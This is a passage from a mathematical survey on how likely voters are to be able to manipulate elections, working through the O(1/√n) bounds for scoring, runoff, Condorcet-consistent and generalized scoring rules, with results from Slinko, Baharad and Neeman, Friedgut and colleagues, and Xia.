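Even the corrected figures measure only a necessary condition for manipulation, and only for one pair of candidates. With three candidates, a voter who prefers a to b already gives a at least one point more than b, and the largest possible difference is two points, so a false ballot can improve a's position relative to b by at most one point. Only one of the three gaps that the formula counts gives any voter an opportunity to manipulate, and the tie-break determines which one.

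These errors happen to cancel in a large electorate. If we count as we did for plurality, there are six ordered pairs and the third candidate trails half the time, so the chance that some voter can manipulate is about 6 × ½ × 0.282/√n, or 0.846/√n. Counting three gaps and one pair gives the same result. The recalculated column therefore approaches the share of manipulable profiles as n grows, even though the formula doesn't count those profiles.

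### Slinko's counting proof

Slinko's 2004 proof counts profiles instead of using the normal distribution. Under impartial culture every profile is equally likely, so the proof only needs to count those in which two candidates' totals are close. It bounds the share of k-unstable profiles, those in which some k voters could together change the winner, so it covers groups as well as single voters.

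The points are whole numbers, with w for first place and 0 for last. Changing k ballots can lower one candidate's total by at most kw and raise another's by at most kw, so a k-unstable profile must contain two candidates whose totals differ by at most 2kw. This interval is wider than the one in Baharad and Neeman's proof because a voter who gives candidate a the most points and candidate b none could swap their points. The voter would not want to do this, but the change still counts toward instability.

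The main step is to count the profiles in which a's total exceeds b's by exactly some number K. We remove a from every ballot and keep each voter's ranking of the other m − 1 candidates fixed. Each ballot has m places for a, so there are mⁿ ways to put a back. We then need to know how many of these insertions can produce the gap K.

Two voters and three candidates are enough to see the idea. Suppose that both voters rank b above c. Under the Borda rule, the nine ways of inserting a produce these values for a's total minus b's:

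| | Voter 2 ranks a last | Voter 2 ranks a second | Voter 2 ranks a first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1 ranks a last** | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| **Voter 1 ranks a second** | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| **Voter 1 ranks a first** | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers in the table increase along every row and down every column. When a moves up on one ballot, a gains points, while b loses points if a overtakes it and otherwise keeps the same score. So if one insertion places a at least as high as another does on every ballot, and higher on at least one, it produces a larger gap. If two different insertions produce the same gap, each must therefore place a higher than the other does on some ballot. For example, the gap is −1 when voter 1 ranks a last and voter 2 ranks a first, and also when they do the opposite.

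Mathematicians call a collection like this an antichain, meaning that no member is below another in the ordering. To find how large an antichain of insertions can be, Slinko uses a result from number theory. In *A Variance Method in Combinatorial Number Theory* (1969), Anderson studied the largest set of divisors of a whole number such that none of them divides another.

The problem can be translated into one about divisors. Let each voter have a different prime number, and let N be the product of the (m − 1)th powers of these primes. A divisor of N contains each prime between 0 and m − 1 times, and this exponent represents the number of candidates whom the voter ranks below a. Divisors of N therefore correspond exactly to insertions, and one divisor divides another when its insertion places candidate a no higher on any ballot. With two voters, three candidates and the primes 2 and 3, N is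 2² × 3² = 36. It has nine divisors, one for each cell of the table, and the largest set in which none divides another is 4, 6 and 9.

The divisors 4 = 2 × 2, 6 = 2 × 3 and 9 = 3 × 3 each have two prime factors, half as many as 36. Mathematicians knew before Anderson that the divisors with half as many prime factors as the number itself, rounded down if necessary, form a largest antichain. If one picks a divisor at random, its number of prime factors is a sum of independent exponents, so the variance of that number is the sum of the exponents' variances. Anderson proved that the share of divisors in this middle group lies between c/σ and C/σ, where c and C are constants and σ is the standard deviation of the number of prime factors.

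Here each exponent takes the values 0 to m − 1 with equal probability and has variance (m² − 1)/12. The standard deviation of the sum over n voters is therefore proportional to √n, and at most Cmⁿ/√n of the mⁿ insertions can produce the same gap, where C depends on m but not on n. The square root arises as it does in the coin-toss calculation. When every exponent is 0 or 1 and n is even, the middle group contains n!/((n/2)!)² of the 2ⁿ divisors, and this fraction is the chance of a tie between two candidates.

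There are ((m − 1)!)ⁿ ways to rank the other candidates, and the same limit applies to each of them. The number of profiles with gap K is therefore at most

((m − 1)!)ⁿ × Cmⁿ/√n = C(m!)ⁿ/√n,

so P(G = K) ≤ C/√n for every K. To finish, add over all the gaps and pairs that matter. There are 4kw + 1 whole numbers between −2kw and 2kw, and m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, so

P(some k voters can change the winner) ≤ (4kw + 1) × m(m − 1)/2 × C/√n ≤ Dk/√n,

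where D depends on m and on the points but not on n or k. (Slinko counts 4kw gaps instead of 4kw + 1, which makes no difference to the form of the result.) For k = 1 this is the O(1/√n) bound.

Because the bound depends explicitly on k, it also covers groups that grow with the electorate. If k is proportional to n^α for some α below one half, the bound is of order 1/n^(1/2 − α). For example, a group of about n^(1/4) voters has 10 members when n is 10,000 and 100 when n is 100 million. Between those two electorates, the bound for the group falls by a factor of 10, while the bound for a single voter falls by a factor of 100.

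### Plurality and other rules with equal points

The antichain argument requires each place on the ballot to earn strictly more points than the place below it. Slinko calls rules with this property faithful. Borda is faithful, but plurality is not, because every place below first earns zero points. In the two-voter example, moving a from last to second on either ballot does not change the plurality scores, so b still has both first places and leads by two. The gap is the same whether a is last on both ballots, second on one, or second on both. Each of these insertions places a higher than the one before, so they do not form an antichain, and Anderson's theorem does not limit their number.

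The result still holds even though the method fails. Slinko's 2002 paper handled plurality separately, and its upper bound of a constant times 1/√n also covers the run-off rule.

We can also adapt the counting argument to cover all scoring rules at once by swapping a and b on each ballot instead of moving a through the ranking. We fix everything about each ballot except which of a and b takes the higher of their two places. Under impartial culture, a fair coin toss decides this for each voter. If the two places earn different points, the toss either adds a fixed positive number to the gap between their scores or subtracts it. Otherwise the toss has no effect.

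Let N be the number of voters whose tosses have an effect. If two different outcomes of these tosses produce the same gap, the set of voters whose ballots favour a in one outcome cannot strictly contain the corresponding set in the other. The sets for a given gap therefore form another antichain, among the subsets of the N voters. The largest such antichain has C(N, N/2) members for even N, so the probability of any one gap is at most about 0.8/√N.

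Under plurality, a toss has an effect when a voter ranks a or b first, which has probability 2/m. For every other scoring rule, the probability is at least as high. N is therefore almost always near or above a fixed fraction of n, and the 1/√n bound follows. The argument uses only independence and the symmetry between a and b, so it doesn't require strictly decreasing points.

Slinko assumes whole-number points, which covers all rational points, since multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the winner. Irrational points cause a smaller difficulty, because the number of possible gaps between −2kw and 2kw can then grow with n, and the bound is no longer a sum of a fixed number of terms. We can instead divide the range into intervals so short that moving a up one place always changes the gap by more than an interval's length. All the insertions with gaps in the same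 interval then form an antichain, and the number of intervals does not depend on n.

### How tight the bounds are

The constants in these theorems are much larger than the true ones. For the Borda rule with three candidates, the best value of C in the antichain bound is about 0.489, which is √n times the peak height of a normal curve with variance 2n/3. The actual probability of a given gap near zero is only 0.282/√n. Using this best value of C, Slinko's argument for one voter adds the bounds for nine gaps for each of three pairs. The total bound on the share of unstable profiles is about 13.2/√n, which exceeds 100% when there are fewer than about 175 voters.

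The true share of unstable profiles is about 3.4/√n in a large electorate. One ballot can shift the gap between a and b by up to four points, when a voter switches from a, c, b to b, c, a, but a voter who actually prefers b can shift it by only one. Instability is thus about four times as common as manipulability for this rule, compared with twice as common for plurality. Applying the Berry–Esseen theorem to all six ordered pairs of candidates and adding the results gives a bound of about 10.5/√n on the share of manipulable profiles, while the true share is 0.846/√n. These bounds are not useful for judging a particular small election, although Baharad and Neeman suggest that concern about manipulation is of second-order importance even with relatively few voters.

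The local limit theorem gives accurate constants for large n because it estimates the probability of each gap instead of bounding it. One can then exclude the gaps that no voter would want to exploit and the cases in which a third candidate is ahead. Without more work, however, the theorem's error estimate is only asymptotic. The counting proof holds for every n and uses no probability theory beyond the calculation of a variance.

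The counting argument depends heavily on impartial culture. If voters are more likely to rank candidate a first than last, the insertions are no longer equally likely, and a small antichain might contain the most probable ones. The Berry–Esseen theorem applies to independent voters with any common distribution of rankings, as long as one ballot's contribution to the score gap is not constant. Uneven support for the two candidates only makes close results rarer, so the O(1/√n) bound still holds. Baharad and Neeman also apply the normal approximation to the majority margin between two candidates, which they need for rules that elect Condorcet winners.

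## Voting rules that obey the bound and rules that do not

The argument for scoring rules works for many other rules as well. Suppose that a rule makes a fixed number of comparisons, J, and that their results determine the winner. Each comparison checks whether some total lies above or below a threshold, and each ballot adds a bounded amount to the total. If every total is further from its threshold than one ballot can move it, no single voter can change the winner. So if each total comes that close with probability at most C/√n,

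P(the profile is unstable) ≤ JC/√n.

Under a scoring rule, each total is the gap between two candidates' scores, and the threshold is zero. In a majority vote between a and b, the total is the number of voters who prefer a, and the threshold is n/2. Under impartial culture, each total is a sum of independent terms, so the Berry–Esseen theorem again gives C. J may depend on the number of candidates but not on the number of voters.

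### Runoffs and eliminations

In a runoff, the two candidates with the most first places go on to a majority vote. Suppose 40 of 101 voters rank a first. Another 31 rank b first, c second and a last. The remaining 30 rank c first, and 20 of these prefer a to b. If everyone votes honestly, c drops out and a beats b by 60 to 41. If one of b's supporters ranks c first instead, c has 31 first places to b's 30, so b drops out and c beats a by 61 to 40. That voter prefers c to a, and so has gained. In the honest vote, a had a clear lead in the first round and won the final easily, and only the contest for second place was close.

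A near-tie at any stage can therefore make an elimination rule unstable. Which candidates remain at a later stage depends on the ballots, but the proof can include every comparison that could arise, one for each pair of candidates and each set of survivors containing them, without calculating the probability of each set. There are 6 such comparisons for three candidates, 24 for four and 11,520 for ten. Under impartial culture, the voters' rankings of any set of survivors are again independent and uniformly random, so each comparison is close with probability O(1/√n).

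Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* describes several elimination rules besides the runoff. Hare's rule, or the single transferable vote, repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places. Coombs's procedure removes the one with the most last places, and the inverse Borda rule removes the one with the lowest Borda score. Nanson's procedure removes every candidate whose Borda score is below average. Slinko states the impartial-culture bound for elimination rules based on faithful scores, which excludes Hare and Coombs because they count only first or last places. Slinko's earlier theorem covers the runoff, and the coin-toss version of the counting argument also covers Hare and Coombs.

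Nanson's procedure is an exception to Slinko's further claim that an unstable profile under any of these rules must contain two candidates with close scores. Suppose that a beats b by 1,000 votes, b beats c by 40 and c beats a by 40. Then a's Borda score is 480 points above average, b's is 480 below and c's is exactly average. Candidates a and c survive the first stage, and c beats a in the second. A voter who ranks a, c, b can report a, b, c, which pushes c below average and elects a, even though no two scores were close. The bound still holds because a candidate's distance from the average is also a sum of independent terms.

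With three candidates, the runoff is manipulable in about 0.75/√n of profiles, roughly half the share for plurality. A voter cannot manipulate a close final, since an honest ballot already helps the finalist they prefer. Opportunities arise instead from near-ties for second place, such as when a leads and b is barely ahead of c. These are as common as near-ties for first, so the six possible orders of the candidates together have probability 1.466/√n for each value of the gap between second and third.

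In 21.8% of these cases, b would beat a, and some of a's supporters can gain by ranking c first to eliminate b. In another 14.8%, a would beat b but lose to c, and supporters of b who prefer c to a can gain by ranking c first, as in the example. Each of these voters moves a vote from b to c, so manipulation is possible at two values of the gap. The total is 1.466 × (0.218 + 2 × 0.148)/√n.

Under the majoritarian compromise, one counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until at least one candidate has a majority of the ballots. The candidate with the most ballots at that stage wins. Slinko (1999), in *The Majoritarian Compromise is Asymptotically Strategy-Proof*, proved that the share of manipulable profiles is O(1/√n). Slinko (2002), in *The Majoritarian Compromise in Large Societies*, gave the same bound for the share of unstable profiles, a stronger result.

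With three candidates and many voters, impartial culture makes this rule almost the same as a scoring rule. Each candidate has about a third of the first places, so nobody has a majority. Each is first or second on about two thirds of the ballots, so all three have a majority once second places are counted too. The candidate with the fewest last places then wins.

### Condorcet winners and what happens without one

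Slinko's theorem for "classical" rules concerns the majority relation as well as scoring. Many rules based on majorities are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that they elect any candidate who beats every other candidate in a pairwise majority vote, called the Condorcet winner. Baharad and Neeman argue that the manipulable share of profiles with a Condorcet winner is O(1/√n), because a few voters can reverse a majority only if it is close.

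They describe the manipulators as reversing the majority for a over b in order to elect b. A voter who prefers b to a can't do that, since the honest ballot already counts for b, but can make a lose to another candidate. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c by a single vote. If a voter who ranks b, a, c reports b, c, a instead, c beats a and there is no Condorcet winner. The voter gains if the rule then elects b. This requires a close majority between a and c rather than a and b, but the rate is the same, because with an odd number of voters any given pair is within one vote with probability about 1.6/√n.

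Profiles without a Condorcet winner do not become rare. With three candidates, a's majority margins over b and over c have correlation 1/3, since four of the six rankings put a above both or below both. For large n, the chance that two normal variables with this correlation are both positive is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 30.4%.

That is the chance that a is the Condorcet winner. Multiplying by three gives a 91.2% chance that some candidate is the Condorcet winner. The remaining 8.8%, the chance that there is none, is the figure Baharad and Neeman cite from Gehrlein and Fishburn. A rule is asymptotically strategy-proof if its share of manipulable profiles tends to zero. Whether a Condorcet-consistent rule meets this condition depends on how it chooses a winner in the profiles with no Condorcet winner.

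A simple fallback is to always elect a. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, a single voter can then manipulate only if b and c are within one vote of each other and a beats exactly one of them. When b and c are that close, a beats exactly one of them a third of the time, so the share of manipulable profiles is about 0.53/√n. This is lower than under plurality, Borda or the runoff.

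Baharad and Neeman give two better-known examples. The Copeland rule elects the candidate with the highest number of majority wins minus losses. The top cycle rule picks a candidate from the top cycle, the set of candidates who can reach every other candidate through a chain of majority wins or ties. Both rules depend only on the m(m − 1)/2 majority comparisons, so a single ballot can change the result only if one of them is close, and both rules obey the bound. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, all three candidates tie under either rule when there is no Condorcet winner. If ties are broken alphabetically, both rules are then identical to the one that falls back on a.

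In Baharad and Neeman's versions, though, a lottery breaks the tie, so it is less obvious what counts as a gain. If the voter who ranks b, a, c can replace a certain win for a with an equal chance for each candidate, the voter gains in expected utility if a is worth less than halfway between c and b, and loses if a is worth more. Brandt and Lederer (2024) explain in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* that, under Gibbard's 1977 theorem on randomized rules, a manipulation succeeds if it raises expected utility for at least one utility function that fits the voter's ranking. One can instead require a gain for every such function. By that standard, no single voter can manipulate either rule with three candidates and an odd electorate, because the only changes that might help replace a certain win for the voter's middle candidate with the lottery, or the reverse.

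A rule can also leave the tie unbroken and return all the tied candidates. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025) studies such rules using the Kelly extension, which counts one set as better than another, roughly, only if each of its members is at least as good as each member of the other. The voter has not gained by this standard either. The 1/√n bound holds under all of these definitions, because a single voter cannot change the lottery or the tied set unless some majority is close.

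### A rule that depends on odd and even totals

Baharad and Neeman also constructed a Condorcet-consistent rule for three candidates and an odd number of voters that violates the bound. If there is no Condorcet winner, a wins when an even number of voters rank a first, and b wins when an odd number do.

Suppose that there is no Condorcet winner and that every majority has a margin of at least three votes, so one ballot can't reverse any of them. If an even number of voters rank a first, a wins. Any voter who prefers b to a can then elect b by ranking a first, which makes the number odd. If the number is odd, b wins, and at least one voter ranks a first, because zero is even. That voter can elect a by swapping a with their second choice, which makes the number even.

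In a large electorate, all three majorities are almost always at least three votes, so the share of manipulable profiles tends to 8.8% instead of zero. About half of all voters can manipulate in each of these profiles. A voter named in advance therefore has about a 4.4% chance of being able to manipulate, whether there are a thousand voters or a billion.

In some profiles without a Condorcet winner, no single voter can manipulate, so Baharad and Neeman's claim that one always can is slightly too strong. Suppose two voters rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a and one ranks c, a, b. Each candidate loses one majority comparison, and a wins with two first places. If a voter who prefers b to a ranks a first to change the count, c loses its one-vote majority over a, and a still wins, now as the Condorcet winner. No other false ballot helps the voter who casts it. Exceptions like this need a close majority,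 so they become rare as n grows.

The parity rule uses the same kind of total as plurality. The number of first places for a has a standard deviation of about 0.47√n, or 47 votes with 10,000 voters. One more first place changes the winner at every total under the parity rule, but at only one or two of the likely totals under a rule with a threshold. The 1/√n bound thus applies to rules whose winner changes at only a few values of each total. A rule can treat all voters alike and respect majorities without having this property.

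Rules chosen at random are manipulable even more often. Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, picked the winner of each profile at random, discarded dictatorships and rules under which some candidate could never win, and counted manipulable profiles in samples of 50,000 rules. With two voters and three candidates, the average rule was manipulable in 30.9 of 36 profiles, compared with 14 for Borda with an alphabetical tie-break. With three voters, the average was 204.3 of 216, compared with 51 for Borda.

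A short calculation explains these averages. In a random rule, each of a voter's five false ballots leads to a randomly chosen winner. The chance that no lie helps is 1 for a voter whose favourite is winning, (2/3)⁵ for one whose second choice is winning, and (1/3)⁵ for one whose last choice is winning. The average of these chances is 0.379, so the expected share of profiles in which nobody can manipulate is 0.379ⁿ for n voters. That gives an average of 30.8 manipulable profiles for two voters and 204.3 for three. With ten voters, fewer than one profile in 10,000 is safe on average. A random rule becomes more manipulable as voters are added because more people might find a successful lie.

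Kelly's averages fell sharply, from 30.9 to 16.5 with two voters, once the rules had to meet the basic standard that a candidate cannot win if both voters prefer some other candidate. But a rule can obey the 1/√n bound without being sensible. Bednay, Tasnádi and Yadav (2021), in *On the manipulability of a class of social choice functions*, study rules that elect the candidate with the kth most first places, and find that the number of manipulable profiles rises with k. With m fixed, all of these rules obey the bound for the same reason as plurality, including the last, which elects the candidate with the fewest first places.

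### Rules with far fewer manipulable profiles

Under a dictatorship every profile is unstable, because the dictator can always change the winner, but no profile is manipulable. Some rules that are not dictatorships have very few manipulable profiles. In *Minimal Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, Maus, Peters and Storcken summarize results on the smallest possible number. If a rule must elect any candidate whom everyone ranks first and must not be a dictatorship, the minimum for n ≥ 3 voters and m candidates is (n − 1)(m!/2 − 1) + 1. The rules that reach this minimum elect one particular voter's first choice in every profile but one. With ten voters and three candidates, 19 of the about 60 million profiles are manipulable.

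If a rule must treat voters alike but needn't respect unanimity, the minimum number of manipulable profiles for three candidates and at least three voters is n, or 10 with ten voters. Six rules achieve this. Under one of them, x wins if everyone ranks x, y, z. Otherwise, y wins if everyone prefers y to z, and z wins in all remaining cases. A voter can manipulate this rule only when they rank x, z, y and all the others rank x, y, z, since that voter can then elect x by copying the others. The rule violates unanimity because it elects z when everyone ranks x, z, y.

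Maus, Peters and Storcken's *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability* considers rules that treat voters alike, look only at first choices and give every candidate some chance to win. If there are more voters than candidates, the least manipulable rule elects a fixed status quo unless all voters rank the same other candidate first. A voter can manipulate only if everyone else ranks some x first, while the voter prefers x to the status quo but likes a third candidate best. The share of such profiles is

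n(m − 1)(m − 2) / (2mⁿ).

For three candidates this is n/3ⁿ, or 0.017% with ten voters and about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ with a hundred. Like majority rule, the rule has a threshold, but it is at unanimity instead of in the middle of the distribution, so random ballots almost never come close to it.

Maus and colleagues note that the Council of the European Union sometimes uses such a rule, but they consider it too rigid for most elections and offer it as a benchmark. The rule also gives one candidate a large advantage. In *Minimally Manipulable Anonymous Social Choice Functions*, they report a general trade-off between minimizing manipulability and treating candidates neutrally.

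### Many candidates

The 1/√n bound assumes a fixed number of candidates. Under plurality, the difference between two candidates' first-place vote counts has variance 2n/m, so when n is much larger than m, a given pair ties with probability about 0.28√(m/n). If the number of candidates grows in proportion to the number of voters, this variance stays constant, and a given pair is as likely to tie in a large electorate as in a small one.

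Adding up the pairs also becomes less useful as m grows. Under Borda, one ballot's largest effect on a score gap and the gap's standard deviation both grow in proportion to m, so the normal approximation for one ordered pair stays near 1/√n. But there are m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so with a million voters and 33 or more candidates, the sum exceeds 100% and no longer gives a useful bound. Such elections may still be hard to manipulate, since most of the close pairs are far behind the leader.

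Dey and Narahari (2013), in *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*, fix the number of voters and let the number of candidates grow without limit. They also change the definition of manipulation, counting a profile as manipulable if an additional voter, with some possible ranking, could gain by misreporting it. Under impartial culture, the share of manipulable profiles does not tend to zero for Borda, for veto (where each voter votes against one candidate), or for approval of k candidates when k is greater than one but a vanishing fraction of the number of candidates.

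For plurality, the result depends on the tie-break. Suppose a new voter joins ten existing voters in an election with 1,000 candidates. With probability about 96%, the ten existing voters all have different favourites, each with one first place. If ties are always broken in the new voter's favour, an honest vote elects the new voter's favourite. If ties are broken against the new voter, a favourite with no other support can't win, and the new voter does better by giving a second vote to one of the ten candidates who already have one. Dey and Narahari find that manipulable profiles become rare with the favourable tie-break but not with the unfavourable one. Under a fixed alphabetical tie-break, the ten existing voters can manipulate as well. Each of the nine whose favourite loses can elect any of the other voters' favourites, and almost certainly at least one of the nine prefers one of those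 candidates to the winner.

Dey and Narahari prove that under the Borda rule, the manipulable share tends to 100% as the number of candidates grows. With enough candidates, at least two of them are probably near the top of every ballot. The leader and the runner-up are then less than m points apart, and a new voter who prefers the runner-up can put the leader last. But the proof needs more than about nⁿ candidates, which is ten billion for ten voters, and even then it guarantees a share of only about 26%. Manipulation is probably common with far fewer candidates, because with ten voters and many candidates the standard deviation of a candidate's Borda score is about 0.91m, while a single ballot can shift the gap between two candidates by almost m points.

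## Whether the rate is exact, for one voter and for groups

Showing that 1/√n is a rule's actual rate requires a lower bound as well as an upper one, because the upper bound also holds for rules that are far harder to manipulate. One such rule keeps the status quo unless all voters rank the same other candidate first. Lower bounds are harder to prove because a near-tie alone does not make a profile manipulable.

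Slinko's 2002 paper on plurality and the runoff gives a lower bound of k/√n for plurality, where k is a positive constant, but only an upper bound for the runoff. The three-candidate constants calculated earlier, 0.75 for the runoff and 0.846 for Borda, suggest that these rules have the same rate, but one would have to repeat the calculation for every rule and every m.

### Lower bounds for every rule at once

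Another group of theorems, the quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, covers nearly all rules at once. These theorems show that a rule can have very few manipulable profiles only if it closely resembles a rule that nobody can manipulate.

Friedgut and colleagues proved such a theorem for three candidates under impartial culture. They define a rule's distance from dictatorship as the smallest fraction of profiles whose winner must change to make the rule a dictatorship. Its distance from having only two possible winners is the chance that the least successful candidate wins. In a large plurality election, a given voter's favourite wins about a third of the time, so the distance from dictatorship is about 2/3. Each candidate also wins about a third of the time, so the second distance is about 1/3.

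If both distances are at least ε, the voters' manipulation powers (each voter's chance of gaining from a ballot picked at random) add up to at least Cε⁶, where C does not depend on n. For neutral rules, which treat all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ε². Friedgut and colleagues say their proof gives an extremely small C but a reasonable C′.

The status quo rule is not a counterexample, because with three candidates each challenger wins in only one profile in 3ⁿ, so ε is also exponentially small. The rule that follows one voter's first choice in every profile but one is not a counterexample either, because it differs from a dictatorship in only that profile.

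The proof starts by assuming that manipulation powers are small. If every voter's preference between a and b is fixed and c's place on each ballot is drawn twice at random, the chance that a wins the first time and b the second is at most six times the sum of the powers. When that sum is tiny, the choice between a and b depends almost entirely on how voters compare a with b. One can then use the rule to build a collective preference for each pair of candidates, and these preferences rarely form a cycle. Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that such preferences can avoid cycles altogether only if one voter dictates them or one candidate always comes top or always bottom. Quantitative versions of the theorem show that if cycles are rare, the preferences must be close to one of these cases, so the original rule must be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

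If n powers add up to at least some constant, the largest is at least that constant divided by n. The manipulable share is at least as large as any one voter's power, so it is at least of order 1/n. For plurality, this bound is far too low. Each voter's power is about 0.081/√n, so the powers add up to about 8 with 10,000 voters, and the sum keeps growing with n. But the theorem must also cover rules that ignore most voters. If three particular voters choose the winner by plurality, the powers add up to 7.4% whether there are ten other voters or a million.

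For four or more candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that if a neutral rule is at distance ε from the nearest dictatorship, its manipulable share is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ m³⁰).

With 1,000 voters, four candidates and ε = 1/2, this bound is about 2 × 10⁻³². The original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one profile out of 24¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁸⁰. The bound's proof is geometric and shows that many profiles lie on the border between three or more outcomes. Relying on these profiles probably weakens the rate, since under plurality a three-way tie has probability of order 1/n and a two-way tie has probability of order 1/√n.

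Neutrality is an awkward assumption here, because an alphabetical tie-break already violates it. If two voters disagree about two candidates, no rule can pick a winner while treating both the voters and the candidates alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the assumption for any number of candidates from three up. Their lower bound is an inverse polynomial in n, m and 1/ε, where ε is now the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. Xia gives it as 1/(n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶), up to a constant, for fixed ε. With 1,000 voters, 1/n⁶⁷ is 10⁻²⁰¹, while 1/√n is about 3%. (Xia's summary mentions only distance from dictatorships, which is not quite enough. A majority vote between two fixed candidates is far from any dictatorship, and nobody can manipulate it.)

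A lower bound that holds for all rules cannot be higher than the share for the least manipulable rule, so it gives little information about Borda or the single transferable vote (STV). For scoring rules and STV, the gap in knowledge before the 2023 paper was in most cases narrower than the one Xia describes, between 1/n⁶⁷ and 1/√n. Walsh (2009) reports in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* that Xia and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2008 that a random manipulation succeeds with probability at least of order 1/n under STV with three or more candidates, any scoring rule with four or more, and Copeland with five or more. The remaining gap was a factor of √n, which is 1,000 in an electorate of a million.

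### Voting rules as regions of space

Xia's *The Impact of a Coalition* closes this gap for most well-known rules, and for groups as well as single voters. It treats a profile as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of voters with each ranking. With three candidates, there are six coordinates, for the rankings abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba. Under Borda, a's score minus b's is the sum of these six numbers weighted by 1, 2, −1, −2, 1 and −1, in that order. Two similar sums compare a with c and b with c, and the signs of the three sums determine the winner.

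A generalized scoring rule is any rule whose winner depends only on whether each of a fixed list of weighted sums of the m! coordinates is positive, negative or zero. A majority comparison can be written as such a sum, with weights of 1 and −1. STV is also a generalized scoring rule, because it compares numbers of first places within every possible set of surviving candidates. Generalized scoring rules are essentially the rules that make a fixed number of comparisons, for which the near-tie argument gave the upper bound.

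Xia (2012) gives examples of rules that are not generalized scoring rules in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* One is a two-candidate rule under which b wins only with a lead of at least n^γ votes, for some fixed γ between 1/2 and 1. If every voter is copied 100 times, b's lead grows by a factor of 100 but the required lead grows by less, so b can go from losing to winning. This cannot happen under a generalized scoring rule, because copying all the ballots equally leaves every sign the same. Baharad and Neeman's parity rule is also outside the class, because whether a total is odd or even cannot be determined from its sign.

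The profiles that elect a fill one or more regions with flat sides, called polyhedra, and so do those that elect b. Each false ballot moves the profile a short step, because one coordinate falls by 1 and another rises by 1. Under Borda with three candidates, the voters who can help replace a with b are those who rank b, a, c or c, b, a. Both types do so by reporting b, c, a, which closes the gap between a and b by one point. A group of B voters can manipulate if at most B such steps lead from a's region into b's. Manipulable profiles therefore form a thin layer along the boundary between the two regions, with thickness proportional to B.

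We can estimate the probability of this layer by counting points. The six coordinates add up to n, so only five can vary freely, and under impartial culture each typically varies by about √n. Most of the probability is spread over about n^(5/2) points, each with probability of order 1/n^(5/2). The layer extends about √n in four directions and B in the fifth, so it contains about Bn² of these points and has probability of about B/√n.

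This is hard to turn into a proof because the error in a central limit theorem is of order 1/√n, the same order as the probability being estimated. An upper bound can absorb this error in its constant. A lower bound cannot, because if the estimate is 0.5/√n and the error might be 0.6/√n, the true probability could be zero.

A thin layer might also contain hardly any points with whole-number coordinates, which are the only points that represent elections. Xia first allows fractional numbers of voters and picks many well-separated points in the layer. A theorem about integer programming then guarantees that the layer also contains a whole-number profile within a fixed distance of each point. Finally, Xia uses a lower bound on the probability of each single profile instead of the central limit theorem.

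### The rate for common rules

The result under impartial culture is that, for each fixed m ≥ 3, every sufficiently large n and every B ≥ 1,

P(some group of at most B voters can manipulate) = Θ(min{B/√n, 1}).

Here manipulation by a group means that its members change their ballots together and all prefer the new winner. The result covers the following rules, with ties broken alphabetically:

- all scoring rules with whole-number points, including plurality, Borda and veto
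- STV and the runoff
- Bucklin, which is Xia's name for the majoritarian compromise
- Copeland, whatever share of a point a candidate gets for a tied majority comparison
- maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst majority defeat is smallest
- ranked pairs, which accepts majorities from the largest to the smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle
- Schulze, which compares candidates by chains of majorities, each only as strong as its weakest link.

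For manipulation, the theorem holds for every rule on this list. It also covers attempts to change the winner by adding or deleting ballots, except under the version of Copeland that gives no points for ties. The same rate holds for the chance that B voters could change the winner, whatever their preferences. With B = 1, the theorem gives 1/√n as the exact rate for a single voter under all of these rules.

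To apply the general method to a rule, Xia has to check that a single voter can manipulate some profile for every large n, and that the point representing perfectly equal support lies on the relevant boundary. For maximin, suppose a loses to c by the same margin as b loses to a, and c loses to b by a larger margin. Then a and b tie, and the tie-break elects a. A voter who ranks b, a, c can report b, c, a, which increases a's margin of defeat and elects b. The near-tie is between the sizes of two majorities, and neither majority needs to be close.

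Xia had proved in earlier work that every Condorcet-consistent rule is manipulable by groups of up to B voters with probability at least of order B/√n, for B up to √n. So no method of choosing a winner when there is no Condorcet winner can bring the probability below this order, though some methods, such as the parity rule's, make it higher.

For generalized scoring rules as a whole, Xia proves only the upper bound, O(min{B/√n, 1}), which holds, as before, because at least one sum must be close to zero. No lower bound can hold for the whole class, because it includes the status quo rule. That rule belongs to the class because all voters rank x first exactly when the number who do not is zero. Xia leaves the design of natural rules with a lower rate as a challenge.

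The theorem provides little information about any particular election. It gives no minimum value for n, and Xia warns that constants in the underlying result may be exponentially large in m.

### When the last-placed candidate wins

Xia also considers a more ambitious manipulation, in which the group elects the candidate who would have come last. For scoring rules with whole-number points other than veto, the probability is

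Θ(min{B/√n, 1}^(m−1)),

provided that n and B are both larger than some constants. All m candidates must be nearly level for this to work, so m − 1 independent gaps have to be small, each with probability of order B/√n. With three candidates, the chance for a group of fixed size is of order 1/n, and doubling a small group quadruples its chance. With five candidates, the chance is of order 1/n² and doubling the group multiplies it by 16.

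Under veto it cannot happen at all. The last-placed candidate has at least an average number of vetoes. Voters who prefer this candidate to the winner are not vetoing the candidate to begin with, and moving their vetoes among the others does not reduce the others' total. At least one of the others will therefore still have no more vetoes than the last-placed candidate. (If all are exactly level, everything depends on the tie-break, which already placed this candidate last.)

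### Other distributions of preferences

Xia's theorems also apply to voters who are independent but not impartial. An imaginary adversary chooses each voter's distribution over rankings from a given set of distributions, to make manipulation as likely as possible. Every distribution in the set must give each ranking at least some fixed positive probability. If some average of the distributions in the set is uniform, the rate for the listed rules is again Θ(min{B/√n, 1}).

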